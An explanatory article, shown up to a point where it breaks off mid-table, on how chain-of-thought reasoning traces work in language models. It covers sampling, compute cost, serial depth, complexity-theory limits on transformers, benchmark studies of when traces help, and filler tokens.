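# Chain of thought as extra computation and as a latent variable: how reasoning traces work, how they are sampled and searched, and what they reveal

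## How a language model produces an answer, with and without a reasoning trace

A large language model continues text by computing how likely each possible next piece is, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. When given a question, the model can answer immediately or write out intermediate steps first. These steps are usually called a *chain of thought* or, more neutrally, a *reasoning trace*. On some kinds of problem, especially mathematics and symbolic logic, models do much better with a trace. People often conflate the question of why the extra text helps with the separate question of whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

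### One token at a time

The pieces of text, called *tokens*, are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because its design is public. Its vocabulary has 129,280 entries, and according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), a table converts each entry into a list of 7,168 numbers, called a *vector*. After that, the model works only on vectors. How text is split into tokens can matter, especially for arithmetic. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues put spaces between the digits of their sums so that each digit would be a separate token.

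The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, blocks of arithmetic that each take the vectors from the block below and output an altered version. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and Meta's Llama 3 405B has 126, according to *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can generate text. Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward network works on every token's vector separately, and *attention* moves information between tokens. For the token at position t, attention computes a weight for each position from 1 to t, makes the weights sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) stops the sum at t, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model keeps the earlier tokens' internal vectors from the same layer in memory for this purpose, and these vectors can carry more information than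 the words a reader sees.

One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*. At the top, the model turns the vector of the last token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, a number that the user or developer sets. Drawing the next token at random with these probabilities is called *sampling*. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.81 at 0.7 and 0.88 at 0.5, and its probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. At temperature 0 the model always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

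Nye and colleagues tested their models on computer programs at temperature 0. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reports sampling 16 outputs per question at temperature 1 to train its reasoning model R1. It lowered the temperature to 0.7 in a later stage because higher temperatures produced incoherent text at that stage. At any temperature above 0, a model can write different traces for the same question and reach different answers. Every method that votes over traces or searches among them depends on this variation.

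After sampling a token, the model appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. *Chain-of-thought* (Hsu, 2025), a set of lecture slides, describes the sequence: a pass over the N tokens of the question yields token N+1, a pass over N+1 tokens yields token N+2, and so on. The text grows with each pass, but the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, stay the same.

### The answer at once, or after a trace

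Here x stands for the question, y for the answer, and z for any tokens the model writes between them. The order is x, y when the model answers immediately and x, z, y when it writes a reasoning trace first.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first shows the model a different problem with its solution. When that sample solution was only an answer, the model also gave only an answer, 27, which was wrong. When the sample solution included its steps, the same model, without retraining, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. In the first attempt, the model had to do both steps of the calculation within its layers before it produced the answer. In the second, it had already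 written the 3 when it reached the last step, so it only had to add 6.

An immediate answer can still involve several steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of these models, calls this *implicit reasoning*. In studies of two-step questions, such as who the mother of a certain song's singer is, early layers worked out the intermediate answer (the singer) and later layers used it to find the final one. The number of layers limits how many such steps the model can carry out. Models also take shortcuts, going directly from the song to the mother because the two often occur together in the training text. In one study covered by the survey, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when the experimenters removed questions open to such shortcuts. A correct immediate answer is therefore rather weak evidence that the model carried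 out the steps.

When a model writes a reasoning trace, attention carries the written intermediate results forward. According to Pan and colleagues, Cabannes and colleagues (2024) identified "iteration heads", parts of the attention mechanism that do this by attending to the model's own earlier output. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5".

Wei and colleagues tested whether the order matters by having the model give its answer before its reasoning. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all. If worked steps in the prompt helped only by calling up relevant knowledge, they should have helped in this order too. The result fits how attention works, because the tokens of the answer y can draw on the reasoning z only if z comes first.

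The training template in *DeepSeek-R1* requires the reasoning to go inside one pair of markers, followed by the answer inside a second pair, so software can separate z from y automatically. In the apple example, the steps and the answer are in one paragraph without markers, so a reader has to decide that y begins at the last sentence.

### What a trace costs

A forward pass takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, according to Lilian Weng's *Why We Think* (2025), a post on her machine-learning blog, *Lil'Log*. There are two because the model multiplies nearly every parameter by one number and then adds the product to a running total.

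For many current models only part of the parameters count. DeepSeek-V3 is a *mixture of experts*: in all but its first three layers, a small selector picks 8 out of 256 sub-networks for each token, and one further sub-network always runs. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and the rule applies to the 37 billion. A one-token answer therefore costs

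$$2 \times 37 \times 10^{9} = 7.4 \times 10^{10} \text{ operations,}$$

and a trace of 2,000 tokens costs

$$2{,}000 \times 7.4 \times 10^{10} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations.}$$

That is 2,000 times as much computation between question and answer, from the same model.

This sum leaves out the processing of the question, which takes the same number of operations per token. With a question of 100 tokens, the immediate answer takes about 7.4 × 10¹² operations in total and the answer after a trace takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, roughly 21 times as many. The rule also leaves out the computation of attention weights, which grows with length because the model weighs all the earlier tokens for each new one. The rule gives a fair estimate for a trace of 2,000 tokens, but a worse one at the lengths DeepSeek permitted in training, which were at first 32,768 tokens per output and later 65,536.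 At 65,536 tokens, the rule alone gives 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations.

A model does the same amount of computation for each token, whether the token is hard or easy. Nye and colleagues thought this was one reason models of the time were so bad at long sums. With a fixed number of layers, a model that must answer in one pass cannot do more computation for a harder problem. A trace makes this possible because a harder problem can have a longer trace. The extra passes also run one after another, each starting from the token the last one produced, whereas the model can process the question's tokens in parallel. *Serial depth* measures this sequential computation, which matters more than the total number of operations.

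### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Language models were writing out their reasoning before the practice was called chain of thought. Ling and colleagues trained models in 2017 to write a rationale before answering algebra problems, and the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography by the writer Gwern, has entries from 2020 in which anonymous forum users got the language model GPT-3 to do arithmetic by having a fictional character talk through the steps. Nye and colleagues made it a training method in 2021, under the name *scratchpad*. Their models learned to write out long addition digit by digit with the carries, on numbers of up to eight digits. Even the largest model they trained for this task, with a billion parameters, failed to learn addition without the scratchpad, but sufficiently large models succeeded with it. Their accuracy on numbers of nine and ten digits, longer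 than any in training, rose with model size. When the task was to predict the output of short artificial Python programs, a scratchpad raised accuracy after training from 20% to 41.5%. A trace can help only if the model has learned to write a sound one. On programs that people had written, with only 374 training tasks, accuracy was 5% with the scratchpad and 10% with direct answers, but with more training data the scratchpad did better.

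In 2022, Wei and colleagues replaced the training with eight worked examples in the prompt. These were enough to more than double the share of problems that the largest GPT and PaLM models solved on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The largest version of PaLM, a Google model, had 540 billion parameters. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters did not benefit, and they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. On problems that needed a single step, the gain was tiny or negative. Later findings about where traces help are broadly consistent with this. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks by Sprague and colleagues, in which nearly all of the large gains were in mathematics and symbolic logic. Some authors still distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a workspace whose stored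 results later steps reuse, and a chain of thought as merely a list of values in sequence. The difference is slight for the model, because it attends to both in the same way.

The third stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's o1 made the approach widely known in 2024, and *DeepSeek-R1* gave a public recipe in January 2025. DeepSeek started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and rewarded correct final answers and use of the right markers, but not the content of the reasoning. The traces of this first model, R1-Zero, grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training changed the model's parameters as well as the length of its traces, so the rise can't be attributed to length alone.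 R1 itself, which was trained further to make its traces readable, reached the level of o1 according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields.

Other developers followed quickly. *101 posts tagged “llm-reasoning”*, an index page on Willison's weblog, lists Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beside the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Later in 2025, OpenAI announced GPT-5 with "thinking built in". As of late 2026, leading models ordinarily write a trace before answering a hard question, and R1's scores are of interest only for the method. Models without a thinking mode have also begun to "think out loud" in their visible answers, which Maini tries to explain in a 2025 analysis listed in Gwern's directory. An experimenter who wants to know what a model can do without a trace therefore now has to prevent it from writing one.

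### Two views of the same tokens

*Why We Think* gives three reasons to let a model write before it answers. One is an analogy with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow modes of human thinking, which is suggestive but hard to test. The other two are more definite claims about the model. Writing gives it extra computation, and the reasoning trace can be treated as a latent variable.

On the view of *computation as a resource*, a network has a certain amount of arithmetic and storage available in a forward pass, and it learns during training to use them. A model that is given more of these when it answers, and trained to use them, should do better. A reasoning trace supplies more, in an amount that can vary with the problem. This view is useful for asking what a model can work out before it commits to an answer, and how much computation it needs to do so.

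On the *latent-variable* view, the trace is a variable that the probability model includes but the data leave out. For example, a textbook problem printed with its answer but no working gives the problem x and the answer y without the trace z. Many different traces could be sampled for the same problem, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them. Weng finds this view most useful for methods that collect many traces in parallel or search among them, which she describes as ways of sampling the traces that are likely given the right answer. The view is used to ask how probable each answer is across all possible traces, and which traces a method should favour.

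Suppose the working for the apple problem takes 40 tokens on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. On the resource view, this adds 40 passes and about 3 × 10¹² operations, the same as 40 dots would add. On the latent-variable view, the working is one of many the model could have sampled. Another might make a subtraction error and end at 27. The model's probability of answering 9 is the total probability of all the workings that end in 9, and this view leaves out how the layers compute those probabilities.

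## Why more tokens mean more sequential steps

A trace lets the model carry out a longer series of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. The extra computation doesn't by itself explain why traces help, because a longer question or a wider network with the same number of layers also adds computation without allowing a longer series of such steps.

### Total computation and serial depth

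Adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions. Someone with enough helpers can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in 500 pairs at the same time, then the 500 sums in 250 pairs, and so on. The total computation is still 999 additions, but the serial depth is 10 rounds.

Now suppose we square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some fixed large number, and repeat this 1,000 times. This again takes about 1,000 operations, but helpers are of little use because each squaring starts from the result of the previous one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this as one of its test problems. Cryptographers conjecture that for suitably chosen numbers no parallel method is much faster than squaring one step at a time, which would put the serial depth near 1,000.

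The design described so far, with attention and a feed-forward network in every layer, is called a *transformer*. It suits problems like the sum because it processes all the tokens of a question in parallel. Its serial depth in one forward pass is its number of layers, L.

### The written token as the way back to the first layer

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write out how the layers connect. In simplified form, the vector at position i in layer ℓ is

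$$h_i^{\ell} = f^{\ell}\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, h_2^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right)$$

In a transformer, each layer computes the vector at a position only from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. If the model works something out in layer 40, layer 41 can use it at that position and all later ones, but layer 5 can't use it at any position. In a model with L layers, any chain of dependent steps within a fixed text therefore ends after L layers, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand.

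Sampling a token gets around this. The model uses the last layer's output vector to choose the token. The token's embedding then enters the first layer at the next position, where all L layers can process it. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero. A standard transformer has no other path from a late layer back to an early one.

This path is very narrow. One choice from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens carries at most

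$$\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits.}$$

A vector of 7,168 numbers, the size in DeepSeek-V3, takes up about 115,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A token carries at most 17 bits, and hardly any new information when the preceding text makes it almost certain. Later tokens can still attend to the rest of the vector, but only from higher layers. For example, if the model computes something in layer 40 and doesn't write it out, layers 1 to 40 can't use it at later tokens.

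A model with L layers produces its first token after L sequential steps, one per layer. The next pass starts from that token and adds another L, so after T passes the longest chain can have up to T × L layers. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so a trace of 2,000 tokens raises the limit from 61 to 122,000. The chain reaches that limit only if each token depends on computation that ran from the previous token through every layer. Much of an ordinary trace is predictable wording that adds little to the chain, and filler tokens that are the same for every question, such as a fixed row of dots, add nothing to it.

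### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone makes six swaps. A model that writes the arrangement after each swap produces the right-hand column:

| Swap | Positions | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | E B D A C |
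| 6 | 1 and 3 | D B E A C |

Each line takes the same small amount of work, whether it is for swap 3 or swap 3,000. The model has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap, then exchange two letters. Five cups have only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 arrangements, so the state takes about 7 bits and would fit into a single token.

A model that answers immediately has to get from the list to D B E A C inside its layers. It could handle the swaps in order, one in every layer or two, but it would run out of layers after a few dozen swaps. Or it could work as in the sum, merging swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and 5 and 6 into a third, and then merging the results. This works because the grouping makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. Six swaps take three rounds and 1,000 swaps take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, though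 slowly, while the number of layers is fixed.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, ran nearly the same game with four lettered boxes on 25 openly available models. Twelve models from the three main families could track the boxes reasonably well in writing. When they had to answer immediately, these twelve were right 4.1% of the time on lists of four or more swaps, about what random guessing among the 24 arrangements would achieve (4.2%). On lists of two swaps, the Qwen3 models improved with size, from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. When the 14-billion model wrote the arrangement after every swap, it was right on 99.7% of the lists of 24 swaps.

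Xin then replaced one arrangement in the model's own trace with a false one and let the model continue. The 14-billion-parameter model carried the false arrangement through to its answer in 99.6% of runs, and no model returned to the true one more than 6% of the time. The models were evidently working from the written arrangements, not from a separate record in their layers.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested larger models on tracking five people who swap rooms up to 1,000 times. Three of ten models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, got all five of the longest lists right by reasoning in text, and four models got none of them right. The sample is small, and Lee, who works at Attractor Dynamics, was comparing the models with a system that leaves the tracking to an ordinary program. A simple program solved each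 of the longest lists in about a quarter of a millisecond. The problem needs little computation in total, and a processor can do its thousand steps one after another.

### Why five objects are harder than four

Computer scientists group problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. The class *TC0* contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however long the input. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (whether more than half of its inputs are 1) and can take any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some power of that length. A longer input therefore allows more work in parallel but no more steps in sequence. Addition and multiplication of long numbers are both in TC0.

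The class *P* contains the problems that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P contains all of TC0. Most researchers expect P to be much larger than TC0, but the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists even whether the two are equal as an open question.

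Under fairly realistic assumptions about its numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the usual proof. Each transformer layer computes weighted averages and simple formulas, which a circuit can reproduce with a few layers of gates. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the circuit does too.

The cup problem is the standard candidate for a problem outside TC0 because of a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s. The theorem concerns *NC1*, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, like the rounds of merging above. Barrington showed that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a list of rearrangements of five objects. If the fixed-depth circuits of TC0 could solve the cup problem at every length,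 they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are, but nobody has proved that they differ.

The argument requires at least five cups. With two cups, a crowd can count the swaps and check whether the total is odd or even, which takes a fixed number of rounds. Rearrangements of three or four cups can be broken down into simpler parts that allow similar shortcuts, but rearrangements of five cups have no such breakdown.

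### How much a trace of a given length adds

Merrill and Sabharwal express the length of the trace relative to the length of the question, n. The table gives their results, with a refinement by Li and colleagues in the second row.

| Length of the trace | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No trace | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more; still TC0 on Li and colleagues' assumptions |
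| Proportional to n | The cup problem, and every other problem that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states; nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Traces of logarithmic length add little because few different ones are possible. For a question of a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, and 20 yes-or-no tokens can form only about a million different traces. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written.

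For the longer traces, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols along a tape. Each token of the trace records one step of the machine. To determine which symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to get the machine's position on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves what it wrote. The construction relies on idealised attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling the vectors. The upper limits in the table hold without these changes.

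Li and colleagues prove that a trace of T tokens is enough to imitate any circuit of T gates, because each token can hold the output of one gate. The model attends to the two earlier values that the next gate takes as input, combines them in its feed-forward network and writes the result. Their theorem allows different weights for each input length, so it doesn't guarantee that a single model could handle every length.

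They also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks: modular addition, combining rearrangements of five objects, repeated squaring, and working out the output of a circuit. The extra information a trace provides in training could explain part of its benefit, so they included a control in which the model learned to predict the same intermediate results at matching places in the question but never received them back as input. On the five-object task, models without a written trace mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, which is chance level with five possible answers. Models that read their intermediate results back solved it, even with few layers. The gap was similarly large for repeated squaring and circuits. On modular addition, which is in TC0, shallow models in the control group also did well at moderate lengths. Since the control was trained on the same intermediate results,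 the gap on the serial tasks must come largely from feeding the tokens back in.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum trace lengths for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads from exactly one position. The trace must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for four problems: parity (whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s), multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

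The proof for parity starts by fixing some of the input bits so that each attention head can attend to only a few positions. Each internal vector then depends on only a handful of the remaining bits. If the trace is short compared with the input, fixing some more bits determines every token in it, including the answer, while other bits are still free to change. Changing any one of those free bits changes the parity, so a trace that short can't give the right answer for every input. Unlike the limits based on TC0, this argument needs no unproved conjecture, but it does depend on the simplified attention.

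Amiri and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 500 bits. The models could skip some steps, and still succeeded when their traces contained only every second or third running parity, but not when the gaps were much larger. In Lee's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap at each length. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 27 per swap on the lists of 300 and 16 on the longest, so a model can use somewhat fewer tokens per swap.

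### From the theorems to real models

People often cite these theorems to explain why real models need to reason in text. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC0.
2. Some problems, such as tracking five cups, lie outside TC0.
3. This limit already matters for texts of the length that people actually use.
4. Training finds the solutions that a transformer's weights could express.

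The conclusion is that real models fail at such problems without a trace and solve them with one.

The limit to TC0 is the most secure part of the argument, since several groups have proved it for different idealised transformers. It is widely believed, but not proved, that the five-cup problem lies outside TC0. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit that needs no such conjecture. They showed that a transformer with L layers can't apply a chain of L functions in sequence if the question is long enough compared with the width of its layers. But in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates that for this limit to apply to a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters, the number of tokens in the question would need more than 10³⁴ digits.

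The theorems are much weaker evidence about practical lengths, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit and don't give the length at which a particular model must fail. If one round of merging swaps takes two layers, a 61-layer model has room for 30 rounds, enough in principle for a billion swaps. The conjecture about TC0 therefore can't explain why models fail at four. It doesn't even apply to Xin's game, because four boxes are among the easy cases. Conversely, Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of digits of precision can't compute parity on sufficiently long inputs, but they found that a single layer was enough at the lengths they tried.

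Training explains more of these early failures. Parity is in TC0, and some transformer variants can express it, yet ordinary training rarely finds a solution that works on long strings unless the model writes intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues explain this using an analysis by Hahn and Rofin. When every bit can flip the answer, the weights must be tuned very precisely, and training, which adjusts them in small steps, tends to miss the right values. With a trace, each step depends on just a few tokens, so the weights can be tuned much less precisely. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports this with a mathematical guarantee for learning parity that is far more favourable with intermediate steps than without.

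Lee's results also suggest that the obstacle is what models have learned. A 27-billion-parameter model was asked to combine two rearrangements of five objects. It was right 3 times out of 100 when it answered at once and 96 times when it wrote out its steps. A model that size has enough layers to combine two rearrangements, and most of its wrong answers copied the second one. Writing out steps was less reliable on long lists. The model made no errors on lists of 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, but it got every step right on only 6 of 8 lists of 128 and 1 of 4 lists of 256. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist for traces of any length, but this model's training had not produced them.

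The theorems show only that, if the conjecture holds, every transformer has some list length beyond which it can't answer without first writing a trace, and that a trace that grows with the list can remove that limit. The length at which real models start to fail has to be measured, and the models that Xin and Lee tested fail on far shorter lists than the theory requires.

### When a trace helped and when it hurt

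In August 2026, Kurtulush reported a test of the serial-depth account on ordinary benchmarks. The study gave each question twice to three models without a built-in thinking mode, once requiring a direct answer, with a limit of 32 tokens on most benchmarks, and once allowing up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. It used 800 questions from each benchmark except HumanEval, which has 164. Kurtulush preregistered the hypotheses after seeing a few early results, predicting that a trace would help on problems with many dependent steps and make no difference or even hurt on questions of fact.

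The table shows how much accuracy changes, in percentage points, when a model uses a trace. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU and ARC-Challenge contain multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
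| MMLU | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The large gains are all in mathematics. A trace made little difference on the knowledge questions, contrary to the prediction that it would do harm there. An early draft reported such harm because of a scoring error. The scoring program took the first capital letter from A to D in the output as the answer, so it recorded A when a model went through the options one by one.

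Comparing problems within a single benchmark is more informative. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a trace correctly answered 54% of problems with up to three steps, 18% of those with four to six, and 7% of those with seven or more. With a trace, its accuracy stayed between 91% and 98%. The longest group has only 14 problems, so the 7% is a single correct answer, but MATH shows the same pattern with more data. Accuracy there fell from 45.5% to 15.4% without a trace and stayed above 82% with one. Problems with more steps also tend to be longer and more complicated in other ways, but if that were the main obstacle, accuracy with a trace should have fallen substantially too.

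Memorised answers don't account for the gap either. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with different names and numbers in the problems, and the gains from a trace were still 60 to 65 points.

The programming results are harder to interpret. Direct answers could run to 256 tokens because a model needs that room to write a function, and code is itself a sequence of written steps, so the comparison was between writing code immediately and explaining it first. Explaining first lowered the smallest model's score by almost 29 points, and Kurtulush doesn't explain why. The paper's breakdown of these tasks by depth is also unreliable. Its figures for the 32-billion-parameter model without a trace average about 16%, which was the overall score before Kurtulush corrected a second scoring error. The corrected score is 62%.

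The classification of the benchmarks is also loose. Kurtulush labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete" (as hard as anything in P) and the knowledge tests TC0. These classes describe problems of unlimited size, while a GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps. The knowledge tests may also show no effect, regardless of their complexity class, because the models already scored up to 95% on ARC-Challenge without a trace and may have seen some of the questions in training.

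Even in mathematics, the study can't fully confirm the serial-depth account, because a trace adds both sequential steps and total computation. Kurtulush acknowledges that the design doesn't separate the two. Separating them requires extra tokens that contain no intermediate results.

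## Filler tokens: extra computation without written reasoning

*Filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, add computation between question and answer without adding intermediate results. The same sequence follows every question, so it contains no information about any particular answer. Some papers call these tokens *pause tokens* or *padding*. Comparing filler with a written trace of the same length helps separate the benefit of extra computation from the benefit of what the trace contains. In theory, filler can help only with some kinds of problem. Many recent large models gain from it without having been trained to use it, though much less than from written reasoning.

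### How a row of dots can help

A dot that comes after the question can attend to every token in it. At the first layer, the dot's vector represents little more than a dot and its place in the row, but each layer can add information from the question and from earlier dots. The model can add different information at different positions in parallel, without any of it appearing in the text. At the position where the model has to answer, attention collects the results from the dots' vectors.

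A problem called *3SUM* makes the division of labour concrete. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, used a version in which the model gets a list of short codes and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero, adding each digit separately and dropping the carries. For the codes 01, 10, 73 and 27, six dots could take one pair each:

| Dot | Pair | Sum | Code needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
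|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 + 10 | 11 | 99 | no |
| 2 | 01 + 73 | 74 | 36 | no |
| 3 | 01 + 27 | 28 | 82 | no |
| 4 | 10 + 73 | 83 | 27 | yes |
| 5 | 10 + 27 | 37 | 73 | yes |
| 6 | 73 + 27 | 90 | 10 | yes |

At each dot, one layer adds up a pair of codes and the next searches the list for the missing code. The answer position then checks whether any search succeeded. A list of 14 codes has 91 pairs, so it needs 91 dots but no extra layers.

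The filler dots have to come after the question, since a token can't attend to later tokens. In an ordinary prompt, only the last few positions can attend to the whole question, and each dot adds another such position.

### Wider but not deeper

In a run of filler dots, the next token is a dot whatever the model has computed, so the dots don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps the way a written result does. This is true even if the model writes the dots itself.

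Pfau and colleagues point out that filler therefore can't take a transformer beyond TC0, the limit for immediate answers. Suppose a circuit of about n³ gates can simulate the model on a text of n tokens. With n² dots added, the circuit needs about n⁶ gates, which is far more but still a power of n. The number of layers stays the same.

Within TC0, dots are most useful for deciding whether some combination of inputs has a certain property. For combinations of k inputs chosen from n, nᵏ dots are enough to give every combination its own position. This number soon becomes impractical, as combinations of three from 1,000 inputs would take a billion dots.

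London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, show how a transformer can use filler tokens to simulate any circuit in TC0. Each gate and each wire has its own token. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer by copying values onto the wires and then combining them at the gates.

London and Kanade prove that filler lets a transformer solve more problems if the precision of its numbers stays fixed as the input grows. A circuit whose number of gates is some fixed power of the input length can imitate the transformer without filler, but with filler the transformer can solve some problems that need larger circuits. The proof allows different weights for each input length. If the precision grows slightly with the input, as the TC0 results assume, it is an open question whether filler lets the transformer solve more problems,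 because mathematicians have not found a way to prove that a problem in TC0 needs large circuits.

Merrill and Sabharwal show in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0 if the number of padding tokens can be any power of n. With written traces of the same length, they can solve every problem in P. Padded transformers can also use *looping*, which means running the same layers repeatedly. With a number of loops proportional to log n, they solve exactly the problems in TC1, whose circuits may have a number of layers that grows with log n. These include the five-cup problem. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that these results hold for various kinds of attention and layer widths, provided each position has enough memory to store its own index.

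### From no gain to gains without training

The first tests of filler tokens on large models found no benefit. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's written reasoning with dots, and Sachan ran similar tests. According to Pfau and colleagues, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. These results did not show whether transformers can't use filler or these models had not learned to. The benchmarks may also have contained few problems that filler could help with.

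Pfau and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to use filler tokens. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on ten million 3SUM problems. On lists of 12 codes, it reached 100% accuracy with dots as filler. Without dots it reached 66%, which they count as near random, even after five times as many training steps. On lists of six codes, the model could learn the task with or without dots.

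To learn to use the dots, the model needed a particular mix of training data. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half contained the sums of all the pairs, written out in an order that didn't depend on the problem. When the researchers trained only on examples with dots, accuracy on lists of 14 codes stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. They also tried written examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning. In eight of nine runs, these examples didn't help the model use the dots. The researchers concluded that ordinary text gives models little opportunity to learn to use filler.

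The gap at 12 codes shows that dots made a solution much easier to learn, but it doesn't prove that a model of this size needs them. Pfau and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that a transformer with only 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 codes in one pass, though they consider the estimate unrealistic because it ignores what training can find.

London and Kanade found something similar for parity. Without pause tokens, their two-layer model's accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Letting every token attend to the whole string, including later bits, kept accuracy nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and pause tokens did better still. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from more positions having access to the entire input. However, no version beat chance until the researchers also trained it on intermediate results. They used running parities for the model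 without pause tokens and, for the model with them, whether the string had at least one 1, at least two, and so on.

Later large models gained from filler with no special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports a test by Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step factual questions rose from 18% to 34% with 300 tokens of counting. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) has the broadest comparison, with 13 models tested on the same 1,000 problems for each of two tasks. The tasks were calculations with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of four-digit numbers. The models answered either at once or after filler that counted from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

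| Model | Arithmetic, at once | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, at once | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
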